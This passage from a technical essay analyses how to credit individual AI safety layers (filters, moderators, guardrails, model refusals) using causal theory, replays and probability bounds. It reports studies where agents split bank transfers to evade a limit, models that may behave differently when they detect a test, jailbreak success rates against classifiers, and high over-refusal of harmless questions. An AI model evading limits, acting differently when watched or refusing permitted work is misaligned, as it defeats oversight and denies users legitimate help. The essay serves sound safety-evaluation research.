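| Fixed rules | +55.3 points | +55.3 | 0.0 |

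The provider had refused all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the 47 benign ones, leaving 26 benign prompts (55.3%) that it did not refuse. No dual-use prompt reached a controller, so neither controller could have added any protection. Every valid output from the Gemini moderator was "allow". Its −4.3 points came from two malformed outputs on benign prompts, because the study's rules counted malformed outputs as interventions.

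This doesn't show that the controllers were useless, because nobody learned what they would have done with the dual-use prompts. The runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash give some indication, because that provider refused nothing and every prompt reached the controllers. The same two controllers added only 6.4 and 2.1 points, neither clearly above zero. But they were judging another AI model's drafts, which can make a large difference. In an earlier, exploratory part of the study, a Claude moderator added 59.6 points on drafts from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

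Mahato made the split after seeing the results and describes it as "accounting over observed actions, not a causal estimate". The split still agrees with the modified Halpern-Pearl test. Setting D to 0 whenever the provider refuses records the same kind of fact as R = 0 in the running example. If we hold D at 0 and remove the provider's refusal, the user gets the draft, so the refusal was a cause of the user not getting it. We can't apply the but-for test without the controllers' verdicts, which are missing.

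In a follow-up with 104 new pairs of prompts, a controller did change the outcome in some cases. The provider refused 92 of the 104 prompts that the dataset marks for refusal, which left 12 for the controllers. The fixed rules intervened on three of those and on no additional benign prompts. Without the rules, the user would have received those three drafts unaltered.

Even then, an intervention may not make the outcome safe, because a warning or redaction may leave dangerous details in the answer. Mahato tested whether three AI models could judge what remained after an edit. With the main method, they identified the direction of a known change in 36.1% to 59.4% of cases, far below the required 90%. A log entry that reads "redacted" is therefore weak evidence that H was 0.

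The systems also blocked many harmless questions. In the main experiment, the system with the Gemini moderator intervened on 48.9% of them and the one with fixed rules on 44.7%. In the follow-up, the rates were 40.4% and 29.8%, and both systems exceeded a 20% limit. They had passed in the main experiment because the limit there applied to ordinary biology tasks, not to harmless questions on sensitive topics. The system with the Gemini moderator intervened on 3.7% of those ordinary tasks and the one with fixed rules on 0.0%.

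Most of these wrong blocks came from the provider too, and a controller cannot undo a provider's refusal. In the exploratory part, Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of 181 legitimate questions, so no controller setting could have brought that system's rate of wrong blocks under 20%.

Mahato recommends evaluating the whole deployed access path instead of a named controller, and recording where each intervention came from. Users experience the whole path, but the source of each intervention matters because a developer may replace part of it. A developer who trusted the first result and replaced Opus 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while keeping the Gemini moderator, would have seen selectivity fall from 51.1 points to 6.4.

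A logging error nearly erased the distinction from the study's records. A provider's refusal arrived as an empty answer with a separate code giving the reason, and Mahato's software at first read only the visible text. Mahato noticed after a few prompts, corrected the software and started again. The corrected record still combines refusals with blocks by the provider's input filter, so it does not show how the 55.3 points divide between the two. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how reliably AI models refuse harmful requests, treats blocks by a provider's interface separately from refusals by the model.

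### Attempted and completed violations

When the threat comes from an AI agent's own actions, the log can include attempts that a safeguard stopped. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes an experiment in a simulated bank, where an agent may transfer at most $1,000 at a time and may not split a larger payment to get around the limit. Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B received the same requests under three conditions. In one, the model could only write text. In the "Soft World", it could make transfers, and the bank recorded violations but did not block them. In the "Hard World", a guardrail blocked prohibited transfers.

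When requests needed some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of Hard World cases and completed one in 41% of Soft World cases. Yu and colleagues conclude that the guardrail suppressed nearly half of the agent's unsafe intentions.

The comparison cannot show that the guardrail reduced completed violations from 82% to 41%, because the 41% comes from the condition without a guardrail, where blocking could not have lowered the rate. The guardrail's effect is the difference between the rates of completed violations with and without it. The study assumes that the guardrail detects every prohibited transfer, so the rate with it should be zero. On these figures, the guardrail reduced completed violations from 41% to zero.

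The factor of two may come from the way the authors counted. They ran 50 scenarios for each model, type of request and condition, but give 100 as the number of cases behind the two rates. If those 100 cases combine both worlds, completed violations were possible in only half of them. An agent that broke the rules in 82% of cases in each world would then have completed a violation in 41% of the 100, and the guardrail's real effect would be 82 percentage points. The paper does not explain which cases the 100 include.

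The guardrail's effect is clearer in single cases. In the paper's example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer, and the Hard World's guardrail blocked the agent's attempt to make it. Nothing else would have stopped the transfer, so the block was a but-for cause of its failure. Whether the block prevented every violation of the policy depends on what the agent did next. In the Soft World, the agent responded to the same request by sending two payments of $1,000, which the policy also prohibits.

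That example raises another doubt about comparing the two worlds. The authors report that the agent received identical observations in both and that they switched off random sampling. The agent should then have taken the same first step in each, but it began with $1,000 in one and $2,000 in the other.

The attempts show that the AI model would have been a poor backup, which counting only completed violations in the Hard World would have hidden. Llama 3.1 never broke the rules when it could only write text, but it usually attempted the violation when it had tools. An engineer whose shadow run asked only for a text answer would have recorded B = 1. A shadow run therefore needs the same tools as the deployed agent, connected to a simulated environment so that they can do no damage.

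### Preemption requires proof

A refusal in a shadow run is evidence that the AI model was ready. To call the AI model preempted, we also need evidence that something kept it from contributing. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, proposes this as a condition on every theory of causation and calls it the *principle of presumption*. By default, a candidate also counts as a cause if it would have passed the but-for test had some of the known causes been different. A theory may treat it as preempted only if some variable that is not a cause shows that it was blocked.

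More exactly, any change to the known causes that would make the candidate a but-for cause must also change the actual value of at least one variable that is not a cause. This must be true whether or not we hold other variables at their actual values. For Billy's throw, that variable is whether his rock hit the bottle. It did not, but it would have if Suzy had not thrown.

In the running example, if we set F to 0, R changes from 0 to 1 and the AI model's readiness becomes a but-for cause of the safe outcome. R = 0 is independent evidence that the AI model was preempted, because it did not cause the safe outcome. If the block were our only evidence, we would be reasoning in a circle, crediting the filter alone because the AI model was preempted and calling the AI model preempted because the filter gets the credit.

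The team claiming sole credit therefore has to produce the "not run" entry from the log. If a shadow run shows that the AI model was ready but the log doesn't record whether it ran on the original request, the principle supports sharing the credit until someone finds out.

The modified Halpern-Pearl test does not always satisfy the principle. In Dyrkolbotn's main example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given him nothing, only her dose caused his death under the test. If her only alternative was half a dose, Jane's dose becomes part of the cause. But nothing neutralized Jane's poison in either case, and it seems odd that her role should depend on what Julie might have done.

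Combined classifiers can have the same structure. The second stage in *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages the scores of the probe and a small external classifier. Suppose a simplified system adds the two scores and blocks a request if the total is at least 1. The probe gives 0.5 and the classifier gives 1. If the classifier's score could have been 0, then under the modified test, only the classifier gets credit. On Dyrkolbotn's principle, the probe contributed too, because both scores went into the total and nothing in the record shows that the system ignored one. That is a fair description of how the block came about, but it is less useful to a developer deciding whether to keep the probe, since the classifier's score was enough to block this request.

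### Tracing causes through signed messages

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) try to build this kind of evidence into the record. Their system investigates accidents involving teams of AI agents and robots. Every message includes its sender's signature, the exact AI model and random seed, a list of the earlier messages it responds to, and its intended effect. Of these, standard agent logs usually record at most the sender's name.

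The analysis first uses a "production gate" to discard any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then applies the modified Halpern-Pearl test to find the causes among the remaining commands and assigns each a degree of responsibility. Where possible, the system checks the result by rerunning the incident without the supposed cause.

Du and Chen tested their method for assigning responsibility on simulated accidents in a facility where robots work near people. Separate code established the correct answers by rerunning each simulation with chosen commands removed. Du and Chen report that the method made no errors across five types of accident, with 300 examples of each. The best language model judges had an average error of 0.303, measured as the total difference between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility.

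In one type of accident, a planner issues a dangerous command, but the dispatcher discards it because a supervisor's halt arrives first. A command from another agent later causes the accident. That command gets a responsibility of 1 and the discarded one gets 0, although the audit still records that the planner broke a rule.

Du and Chen call this preemption, but it is easier to judge than the filter with a ready backup. The halt had already stopped the first command, so removing the later command prevents the accident, and the but-for test gives the right answer. A baseline method that changes one step at a time also made no errors here. Du and Chen prove that, in all their accident types, the modified test never needs to hold another variable fixed once the gate has acted. The perfect score therefore doesn't show how well the system would handle an early exit, where the test depends on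 holding R = 0 fixed.

A harder comparison uses two accidents with identical transcripts. In both, two agents order a robot to speed up, and either order would be enough to cause the harm. Both orders take effect in one accident, but in the other a lock on the equipment blocks the second order. A method that uses only the transcript must give the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong. Audita distinguished them every time because its record includes the orders' effects. The same problem arises with a filter in log-only mode, because its "flagged" entry can look identical to one from a filter that blocks.

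The separate code also helped reveal an error in the gate, which had been discarding halt commands because they were halts, even when their effects reached the outcome. In some accidents, a halt contributed to the harm by changing the timing. For example, a robot that stops and then resumes can enter a corridor just as a person comes back through it. The faulty gate assigned too little responsibility in these cases. A review of AI safeguards would make the same mistake if it assumed that anything labeled a safety action can only prevent harm.

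Another result is relevant to reviews that ask an AI model which safeguard deserves credit. Du and Chen included 300 accidents that no agent had caused. Audita blamed no agent, but the language model judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

All of this evidence comes from simulations and language model pipelines that the researchers could rerun. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language model judges. The record must also contain every channel of influence. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, the system missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it did not wrongly assign responsibility to any agent.

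### Anthropic's figures for its own layers

Anthropic publishes figures for several of its safeguard layers. Its *next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the figures for the first generation of classifiers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer layer in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding.

| Layer | Reported result | What the result leaves open |
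|---|---|---|
| First-generation classifiers | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4%, and refusals of harmless queries rose by 0.38% | Which of the stopped attacks Claude would have refused anyway |
| Newer classifier system | In over 1,700 hours of attacks by testers, none got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model | How much the probe and the second stage each contributed |
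| Self-assessment | Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives | How much misuse both missed |

The first result is the most informative about what the classifiers add, because it compares the same kind of attack with and without them. The 86% counts only attacks that got past Claude's trained refusals, which stopped the other 14%. But *Exstill* notes that the attacks were 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, so the result is little help in judging a particular request that a classifier blocked in production, where the mix of attacks is different.

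Self-assessment comes closest to providing the log that a causal review needs. For each conversation, Claude records whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. These records provide evidence for both T and R. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had missed. Anyone who relied only on those methods would have counted some of these conversations as harmless.

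This record has two gaps. Claude makes the assessment after it responds, so it doesn't assess requests that a filter blocks before they reach it. B therefore remains unknown in the cases where teams are likely to disagree about credit. The second gap is that Claude assesses its own refusals. If it mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, it may both answer the request and record that there was no threat. The stronger classifier provides some check on this, but a person's judgment of a random sample would be more independent.

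None of these figures gives the share of blocked production requests that another layer would have stopped. *Constitutional Classifiers++* comes closer by comparing how different classifiers scored the same jailbreak attempts. The errors of a probe and an external classifier were more independent than those of two external classifiers, so a probe is more likely to catch what an external classifier misses than a second external classifier is. The comparison required both verdicts on every attempt, which a production log with early exit does not provide.

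## Running the case again and estimating how often the safeguard was needed

The log of the hospital request shows that the filter blocked it, but not what the AI model would have done with it. An engineer can try to find out by running the request through the system again on a test server with something changed. This replay carries out the intervention that the equations only describe. It can show more than a shadow run of the AI model alone, because the engineer can switch off any safeguard and see the pipeline's final output.

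### Replay designs

Suppose the developer collects 1,000 harmful requests and replays each of them under four settings. As in the running example, a safeguard is either ready for a given request or not. Both are ready for 960 of the requests, only the filter for 20, only the AI model for 15, and neither for 5. The harm rates are then:

| | AI model can refuse | AI model cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|
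| Filter on | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Filter off | 2.5% | 100% |

The design that requires the least testing switches off one safeguard at a time. Removing only the filter raises the harm rate by 2.0 percentage points, and removing only the refusals raises it by 1.5. Removing both raises it by 99.5 points, but a reviewer who ran only the first two tests might conclude that neither safeguard matters much.

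Testing every combination of safeguards shows where they overlap. The separate effects of the two safeguards add up to 3.5 points. The remaining 96.0 points of their combined effect come from the 960 requests that either safeguard would have stopped alone. But the number of combinations doubles with each added safeguard, so a pipeline of seven requires testing 128.

Another design switches off one safeguard and makes the backups respond as they did in the original run. This turns the modified Halpern-Pearl test into an experiment. With early exit, the AI model never refused the 980 requests that the filter blocked, so the replay must keep it from refusing them, perhaps by using a version without refusal training. Those 980 requests then cause harm, as do the 5 that nothing stopped, and the harm rate is 98.5%. If the safeguards run in parallel, the AI model did refuse 960 of the requests that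 the filter blocked, and holding those refusals in place leaves the harm rate at 2.5%. The replay can therefore distinguish preemption from overdetermination, which the four rates in the table cannot do because they are the same for both pipelines.

Much of that result follows from the log and the equations. The replay also checks the equation for H, because a model that doesn't refuse may still fail to write working attack code. If the model fails, the filter blocked a request that posed no real threat.

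*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to handle steps that interact. A Shapley value averages the effect of removing a step over every order in which the steps could be removed. In the table, removing the filter adds 2.0 points if it goes first and 98.0 if it goes second, for an average of 50.0. The refusals get 49.5. This is a reasonable way to divide 99.5 points between two teams, but it gives the same answer for both pipelines, so it does not show which safeguard caused the safe outcomes.

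Some developers already test combinations of safeguards. *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (2026) describes a "defense lattice", a set of test endpoints with different defenses switched on. Two of its six endpoints run a live Gemini model, and the other four replace the model with a stub that echoes every request. The live endpoints differ only in whether an input filter with nine text patterns is on, so comparing them measures the filter's effect when the model can also refuse requests. Comparing two of the stub endpoints, one with only that filter and one with no defenses, measures its effect when nothing else can stop a request. A large gap between the two effects would suggest that the filter and the model's refusals are redundant.

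If safeguards tend to fail on the same requests, multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates how often they all fail. In the example, the filter misses 2.0% of the requests and the AI model misses 2.5%, so 0.05% would get past both if they failed independently. In fact, 0.5% get past both, ten times as many. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of seven defenses against jailbreaks, in which more attacks got past the whole stack than multiplication predicted. Failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. Almost all of the correlations disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty, which suggests that hard attacks tend to get past several defenses at once.

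Successes also overlap, as *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports. Its data include the monitors' scores for each request and whether the model complied, so an investigator can fill in the whole table.

Running the same prompts without the safeguard can show how often it changed the outcome. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested an AI model with and without an input filter. In one dataset, the filter blocked 24 harmless prompts and the model refused 3 more. Without the filter, the researchers recorded only 3 refusals in that dataset. Unless the model's behavior varied between runs, it would have refused at most 3 of the 24 blocked prompts, so at least 21 of the blocks changed what the user received. One of the 3 refusals recorded without the filter was a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties, which a keyword detector had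 misclassified.

### Replaying an agent's run

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, and investigators usually explain its failures by reading the transcript. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects to this practice. One method it criticizes, AgentLocate, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome. AgentLocate has a language model read the log and estimate what would have happened, without making the correction and running the agent again. An explanation of why an agent did no harm has the same weakness if nobody runs the alternative.

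A rerun of the whole task may diverge from the original for reasons unrelated to the change. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore keeps everything before a chosen decision fixed, changes only the model's input at that point, and compares samples from the original and changed versions. *Causal Agent Replay* resamples one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses replay to score a supervisor that replaces an agent's actions, based on the effect of each replacement. Each replay with a changed action has a control that restores the same state and repeats the original action. Suppose a supervisor replaced an agent's command to delete a database. If the agent deletes the database in 14 of 20 replays without the supervisor and in none of 20 controls with the supervisor, the supervisor probably prevented the deletion. If the database also disappears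 in some controls, the replay has failed to reproduce the original conditions. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies two reasons for such failures, randomness and hidden state, and examines which reconstructed situations are good enough to analyze.

### Random outputs and paired draws

A language model's output is partly random, so a rerun may differ from the original even if nothing has changed. Suppose the safeguard is a safety instruction in the model's prompt. The model refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time with the instruction and 60% of the time without it. On one occasion, the instruction was present and the model refused. How likely is it that the model would have complied that time without the instruction?

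Without the instruction, the model complies in 40% of fresh reruns, but this rate doesn't quite measure how likely it was to comply on the original occasion if the instruction had been absent. Beckers points out that intervening and then observing is different from observing and then asking what an intervention would have changed. We have already seen a refusal, which is evidence about the random draws on that occasion, so a faithful replay should use the same draws.

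*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to rerun a language model with the same randomness. At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The *Gumbel-max trick* adds an independent random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a standard Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−x)), this picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. Because all the randomness is in the added numbers, an engineer can keep them, change the prompt or the model, and generate the text again. If nobody recorded the numbers, the method samples ones that would have produced the observed text.

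We can work out the result if the model in the example has only two possible answers, "refuse" and "comply". Any draw that leads the model to comply when the instruction is present also leads it to comply when the instruction is absent. The model complies on 10% of draws with the instruction present and 40% with it absent, so the instruction changes the answer on 30% of draws. The model refused with the instruction present, which happens on 90% of draws, so the probability that it would have complied without the instruction is 30/90, or about 33%.

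This number depends on how the sampling works. A sampler that used its random numbers differently could have the same refusal rates, 90% with the instruction and 60% without it, but refuse with the instruction on every draw where it would comply without it. The probability would then be 40/90, or about 44%. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can give the same predictions for every intervention but different answers about what would have happened on a particular occasion. They justify the Gumbel version by its simplicity and its long use in research on decision-making. A developer who actually uses Gumbel sampling and stores the draws has a better justification.

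The same technique has been used for other purposes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives two models the same random numbers to compare them. This approach could also test whether a new model is as good a backup as the old one. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) rewrites student essays as if they had earned a different score, reusing the noise to keep each new essay close to the original.

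Paired draws don't help with the filter in the running example, because the AI model never processed the blocked request and there are no draws to recover. Unless the system gives each request a random seed on arrival, the best substitute for B is a probability of refusal, estimated from many runs.

Switching off a safeguard inside a model can also change the model's other behavior. Ravfogel and colleagues applied common editing techniques to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b and compared texts generated with the same random noise. Edits meant to change only one thing, such as how a model treats gender, also altered unrelated completions. A model edited to stop refusing may therefore write code better or worse than the deployed model would have.

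### Users and test conditions

Replaying a blocked message shows how the AI model might have answered it, but not what the user would have done next. The blocked user received an error notice and may have given up. Without the filter, the same user might have tried again after a polite refusal. If the model refuses each attempt independently with probability 90%, someone who tries ten times gets the code with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A single replay would most likely show a refusal and suggest that the user would have left with nothing. To estimate the outcome of the whole conversation, the engineer needs a simulated user, and the estimate then depends on how closely that simulation matches real attackers.

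The AI model may also detect that it is being tested, because a sandbox with an empty mailbox and a made-up hospital looks different from a real deployment. It may then refuse a request it would otherwise have carried out, so the replay overstates how well the backup would have worked and understates the filter's contribution. One check is to replay requests that the model processed in deployment, with nothing changed, and see whether it behaves the same way. This check doesn't cover blocked requests, which may be the ones that look most like tests.

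### When a network compensates

A single AI model can also contain redundancy. To learn which part of a network produces a behavior, researchers often disable one part and see what changes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer, a component that moves information between positions in the text, caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have explained the redundancy.

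*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to several models and to individual attention heads, the smaller units that make up such a layer. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied between heads.

A model may still refuse after a developer disables the heads thought to produce refusals, even if those heads caused the original refusal. Later parts of the network can compensate for the loss, just as a model that is ready to refuse can do so when a filter is removed. To measure the heads' own contribution, the developer has to hold the later parts at their recorded activity so that they cannot react to the change.

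Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)* proposes applying actual causation to network components in this way. It notes that a component with an average importance of 0.5 over 100 inputs may contribute moderately to all of them, or be decisive for half and irrelevant to the rest. It also describes components whose effect is visible only when their backups are disabled. Nobody has yet written the program that would run the test.

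### Beckers's definition for models with chance

The equations so far give every variable exactly one value, but Beckers's 2025 definition of actual causation allows equations that leave several values open. In the running example, we could drop B and say that R is 0 if the filter blocks the request, and may be 0 or 1 if a harmful request gets through. In the actual case, F is 1 and H is 0. If we set F to 0, R may be 0, and H would then be 1. Harm might therefore have occurred without the block. For Beckers, that possibility is enough for the outcome to depend on the block, so the block is a cause and we don't have to hold anything fixed.

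If we put B back and the AI model is certain to refuse, this no longer works. Beckers then allows *structural simplifications* of the causal model. We may delete an arrow between two variables if no other path connects them, and let the variable it pointed to take any value that the deleted input could have given it. But when the remaining inputs have their actual values, that variable must still be certain to take its actual value.

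Deleting the arrow from R to H meets these conditions. When the filter blocks the request, H is 0 whatever R is. When the filter doesn't block it, H may be 0 or 1. Harm might have occurred without the block, so the block is a cause. The AI model's readiness is not a cause, because its only path to H runs through the deleted arrow. We also can't give the readiness an influence by deleting the arrow from F to R, because R could then have been 1, and it was actually 0.

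These verdicts match those of the modified test, and they make intuitive sense for a backup that sometimes fails. But the definition contains no probabilities, so the filter gets the same "yes" whether the AI model refuses half of such requests or all but one in a million. Beckers leaves a probabilistic version to future work.

### The probability of necessity

Pearl's *probability of necessity* quantifies the but-for test. For a safeguard, it is the probability that the outcome would have been harmful without the safeguard, given that the safeguard was on and the outcome was safe. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) work out what we can learn about this probability from experiments.

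Suppose a developer switches a safeguard on or off at random. Each case belongs to one of four types, whose shares add up to 1:

- *a*: safe with or without the safeguard
- *b*: safe only with the safeguard
- *c*: safe only without the safeguard
- *d*: harmful either way

Each case runs only once, so nobody can tell which type it is. But random assignment gives both groups the same mix of types. Let p₁ be the share of safe outcomes with the safeguard on and p₀ the share with it off. Then p₁ = a + b and p₀ = a + c. The probability of necessity, PN, is the share of type *b* among the cases that are safe with the safeguard on, so PN = b/(a + b) = b/p₁.

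We know p₁ and p₀ but not b. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = p₁ − p₀ + c, so b is at least p₁ − p₀. It cannot exceed p₁, or 1 − p₀, which equals b + d. Therefore:

max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

If outcomes are safe in 99.9% of cases with the safeguard and 98% without it, the probability that a given safe outcome depended on the safeguard is between 0.019/0.999 and 0.020/0.999, or about 1.9% and 2.0%. If the developer looks only at real threats, and 95% end safely with the safeguard and 60% without it, the probability is between 0.35/0.95 and 0.40/0.95, or about 36.8% and 42.1%.

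Harmless traffic accounts for most of the difference. If threats make up 5% of requests, the safeguard in the second example would have a probability of necessity between about 1.8% and 2.0% over all requests. A developer who reports this probability therefore has to state which cases it covers.

The lower bound is exact if c = 0, meaning the safeguard never causes harm in a case that would have been safe without it. Tian and Pearl call this assumption *monotonicity*. It is plausible for a filter that can only block messages, but false for the monitor that orders a harmful draft and occasionally fails to delete it, or for a halt that leaves a robot in someone's path. In both examples above, the gap between the bounds is (1 − p₁)/p₁, so the assumption matters little if nearly every outcome is safe with the safeguard on.

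Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure more than doubled the risk, which guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. The safeguard in the second example would not get credit for a typical safe outcome by that standard, because its probability of necessity is at most 42.1%. Yet it reduced harm among threats from 40% to 5%. The *probability of sufficiency* reflects this reduction better. It is the probability that the safeguard would have made the outcome safe, given that it was off and harm occurred. Here it is at least 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%. This measure is close to readiness and is more useful for deciding whether to keep the safeguard.

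From logs alone, the probability of necessity, meaning the probability that a safe outcome would have been unsafe without the safeguard, could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the safeguard is on only for new accounts, which send half the traffic. In the logs, 95% of requests from new accounts and 98% from old ones end safely, so the safeguard looks useless or worse. The developer then runs a brief trial with the safeguard off for a random sample of all traffic, and 80% of those requests end safely. Tian and Pearl's formula for combining the logs with the trial gives a lower bound of (0.965 − 0.80)/0.475 and an upper bound of (0.20 − 0.01)/0.475, where 0.965 is the share of all logged requests that end safely, 0.475 is the share that come from new accounts and end safely, and 0.01 is the share that come from old accounts and end unsafely. The probability that a safe outcome for a new account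 depended on the safeguard is therefore between about 35% and 40%.

Without further assumptions, no method can narrow these bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how knowing part of the causal structure can tighten them. This should help developers, who know how the parts of their own pipeline connect.

### Backups and the search for witnesses

The probability of necessity has the same weakness as the but-for test, because a backup lowers it. In the table of four harm rates, when the AI model cannot refuse, the filter stops 980 of the 1,000 requests and nothing else would have stopped them, so its probability of necessity is 100%. When the model can refuse, 995 requests end safely, but only 20 of those outcomes depended on the filter. The probability falls to about 2%, although the filter blocks the same 980 requests.

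*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which estimating how often a change would have altered the outcome also ranks causes in the wrong order. A bank checks the credit of 90% of men and only 20% of women, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without checking it. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit with probability 0.9 and approved the loan despite the failed check with probability 0.05, giving her a 4.5% chance of getting the loan. If she had had good credit, the bank would have checked it with probability 0.2 and approved the loan with probability 0.9, giving her an 18% chance. By this measure, her credit mattered more than her gender, even though the bank never checked her credit. The bank's refusal to check corresponds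 to early exit, and Alice's credit corresponds to the AI model that never received the request.

The proposed solution, *probabilistic causal impact*, brings back witnesses. It samples many possible witnesses and averages the results, rather than checking whether at least one reveals a dependence. In Alice's case, gender ranks above credit when the method holds fixed that she did not fail a credit check. The method matched actual causation in all ten of the paper's checks, which included overdetermination and preemption. Exact search exceeded a one-hour limit on inexpensive hardware at 17 variables, but sampling still identified the right cause 85% of the time with 89 variables.

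The method is fast, but its sample may miss a cause that only a rare combination of held variables reveals. The analyst chooses how much weight each combination gets, so two safeguard teams could get different scores by choosing different weights. The method also needs a causal model that already includes good estimates of how often each safeguard fails.

The exact algorithm of Woydt and colleagues avoids sampling but needs every equation in full. It builds a *witness map* by starting from the outcome and repeatedly either keeping a variable or replacing it with its direct causes. For each set of variables, the map lists the situations in which the outcome would have been different, so the algorithm can test a candidate by looking it up. With 16 variables, the program ran out of memory on a 32-gigabyte machine, and each further two-valued variable doubles the number of situations. Extending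 the algorithm to models with probabilities remains an open problem. For a pipeline with a few safeguards, the exact method is safer if the equations are known, but sampling makes more sense if the main uncertainty is how often the AI model refuses.

### Leaving some traffic unprotected

To measure p₀ directly, a developer has to switch a safeguard off for some real users, which is hard to justify for severe harms. Participants in a medical trial can consent to the risk, but if a user attacks a hospital's records, the people at risk are the hospital's patients, who aren't part of the conversation and don't know about the trial.

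Severe harms are also too rare for such a trial to be informative. Suppose one occurs once per million requests without the safeguard and once per ten million with it. With ten million requests in each group, we would expect ten harms in the unprotected group and one in the other, so the developer would have allowed about nine preventable harms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. A ten-to-one split would miss that threshold, because even if the safeguard had no effect, 11 harms would split at least that unevenly in its favor about 0.6% of the time.

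A trial is easier to defend if the harm is minor and reversible, such as spam, or if the developer is adding a new safeguard and the control group keeps all the existing ones. If the developer has to introduce the new safeguard gradually anyway, it can choose at random which users get it first. A trial of an added safeguard measures what it contributes beyond the existing ones, so the measured effect will be small if those already work well.

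The guidelines mainly cover trials that give only some people access to AI, but several of their warnings apply here. One is about *spillover*, where one participant's treatment affects another participant. If the developer leaves a random 1% of requests unprotected, an attacker who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance that at least one will be unprotected. Assigning whole accounts or organizations to a group reduces this problem, though an attacker can open several accounts. The guidelines also recommend keeping the same model version throughout, since updating the model halfway through would change the backup.

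Deterrence causes a subtler kind of spillover. If attackers believe that the filter covers everyone, they stay away from both the filtered and the unfiltered group. Attack rates in the two groups then differ little, and the trial's estimate leaves out the attacks that the filter's reputation prevented.

### Substitutes for a live trial

The most direct substitute is the shadow run. The developer can take a random sample of the harmful requests that the filter blocked and do a shadow run for each one. The share of runs that produce working attack code estimates how often the outcome depended on the block. This method exposes nobody to the harm, but the estimate has all the limitations of replays, especially for attackers who would have tried again.

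Tests before deployment can supply both rates. In Anthropic's jailbreak tests of its first classifiers, 14% of attempts ended safely without the classifiers and 95.6% with them, so the probability of necessity is between about 85% and 90%. This is far higher than in the earlier examples because most of these attacks got past the AI model's own refusals. The estimate may not hold for the mix of attacks in production.

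A developer may also have results from a trial of an older version of the safeguard. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such results to calculate bounds on the effect of a new version without running another trial. The paper considers models that advise people, such as a diagnostic aid for radiologists, which are similar to a monitor that sends alerts to human reviewers.

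The basic idea can be adapted to an automatic filter. Suppose the old and new filters give the same verdict on 90% of the threats in the old trial, and 96% of those ended safely with the old filter. Anywhere from none to all of the other 10% could have ended safely with the new filter, so its overall safe rate is between 86.4% and 96.4%. The lower limit rises if the new filter is right and the old one wrong about all of that 10%, and we assume that a correct verdict never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. Any threat in the 10% that ended safely with the old filter would then also have ended safely with the new one. If 40% of them did, the lower limit is 90.4%.

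When people act on the verdicts, outcomes also depend on how much they trust the model. Zhang and colleagues assume that people rely more on a model that performs better, which improves outcomes when the model is right and worsens them when it is wrong. Their tests, which compare average outcomes in the old trial, can show that such an assumption is false but cannot prove it true. Their method also requires that the verdicts do not affect whether a case is really a threat. A filter violates that condition if it deters attackers or leads them to reword their requests.
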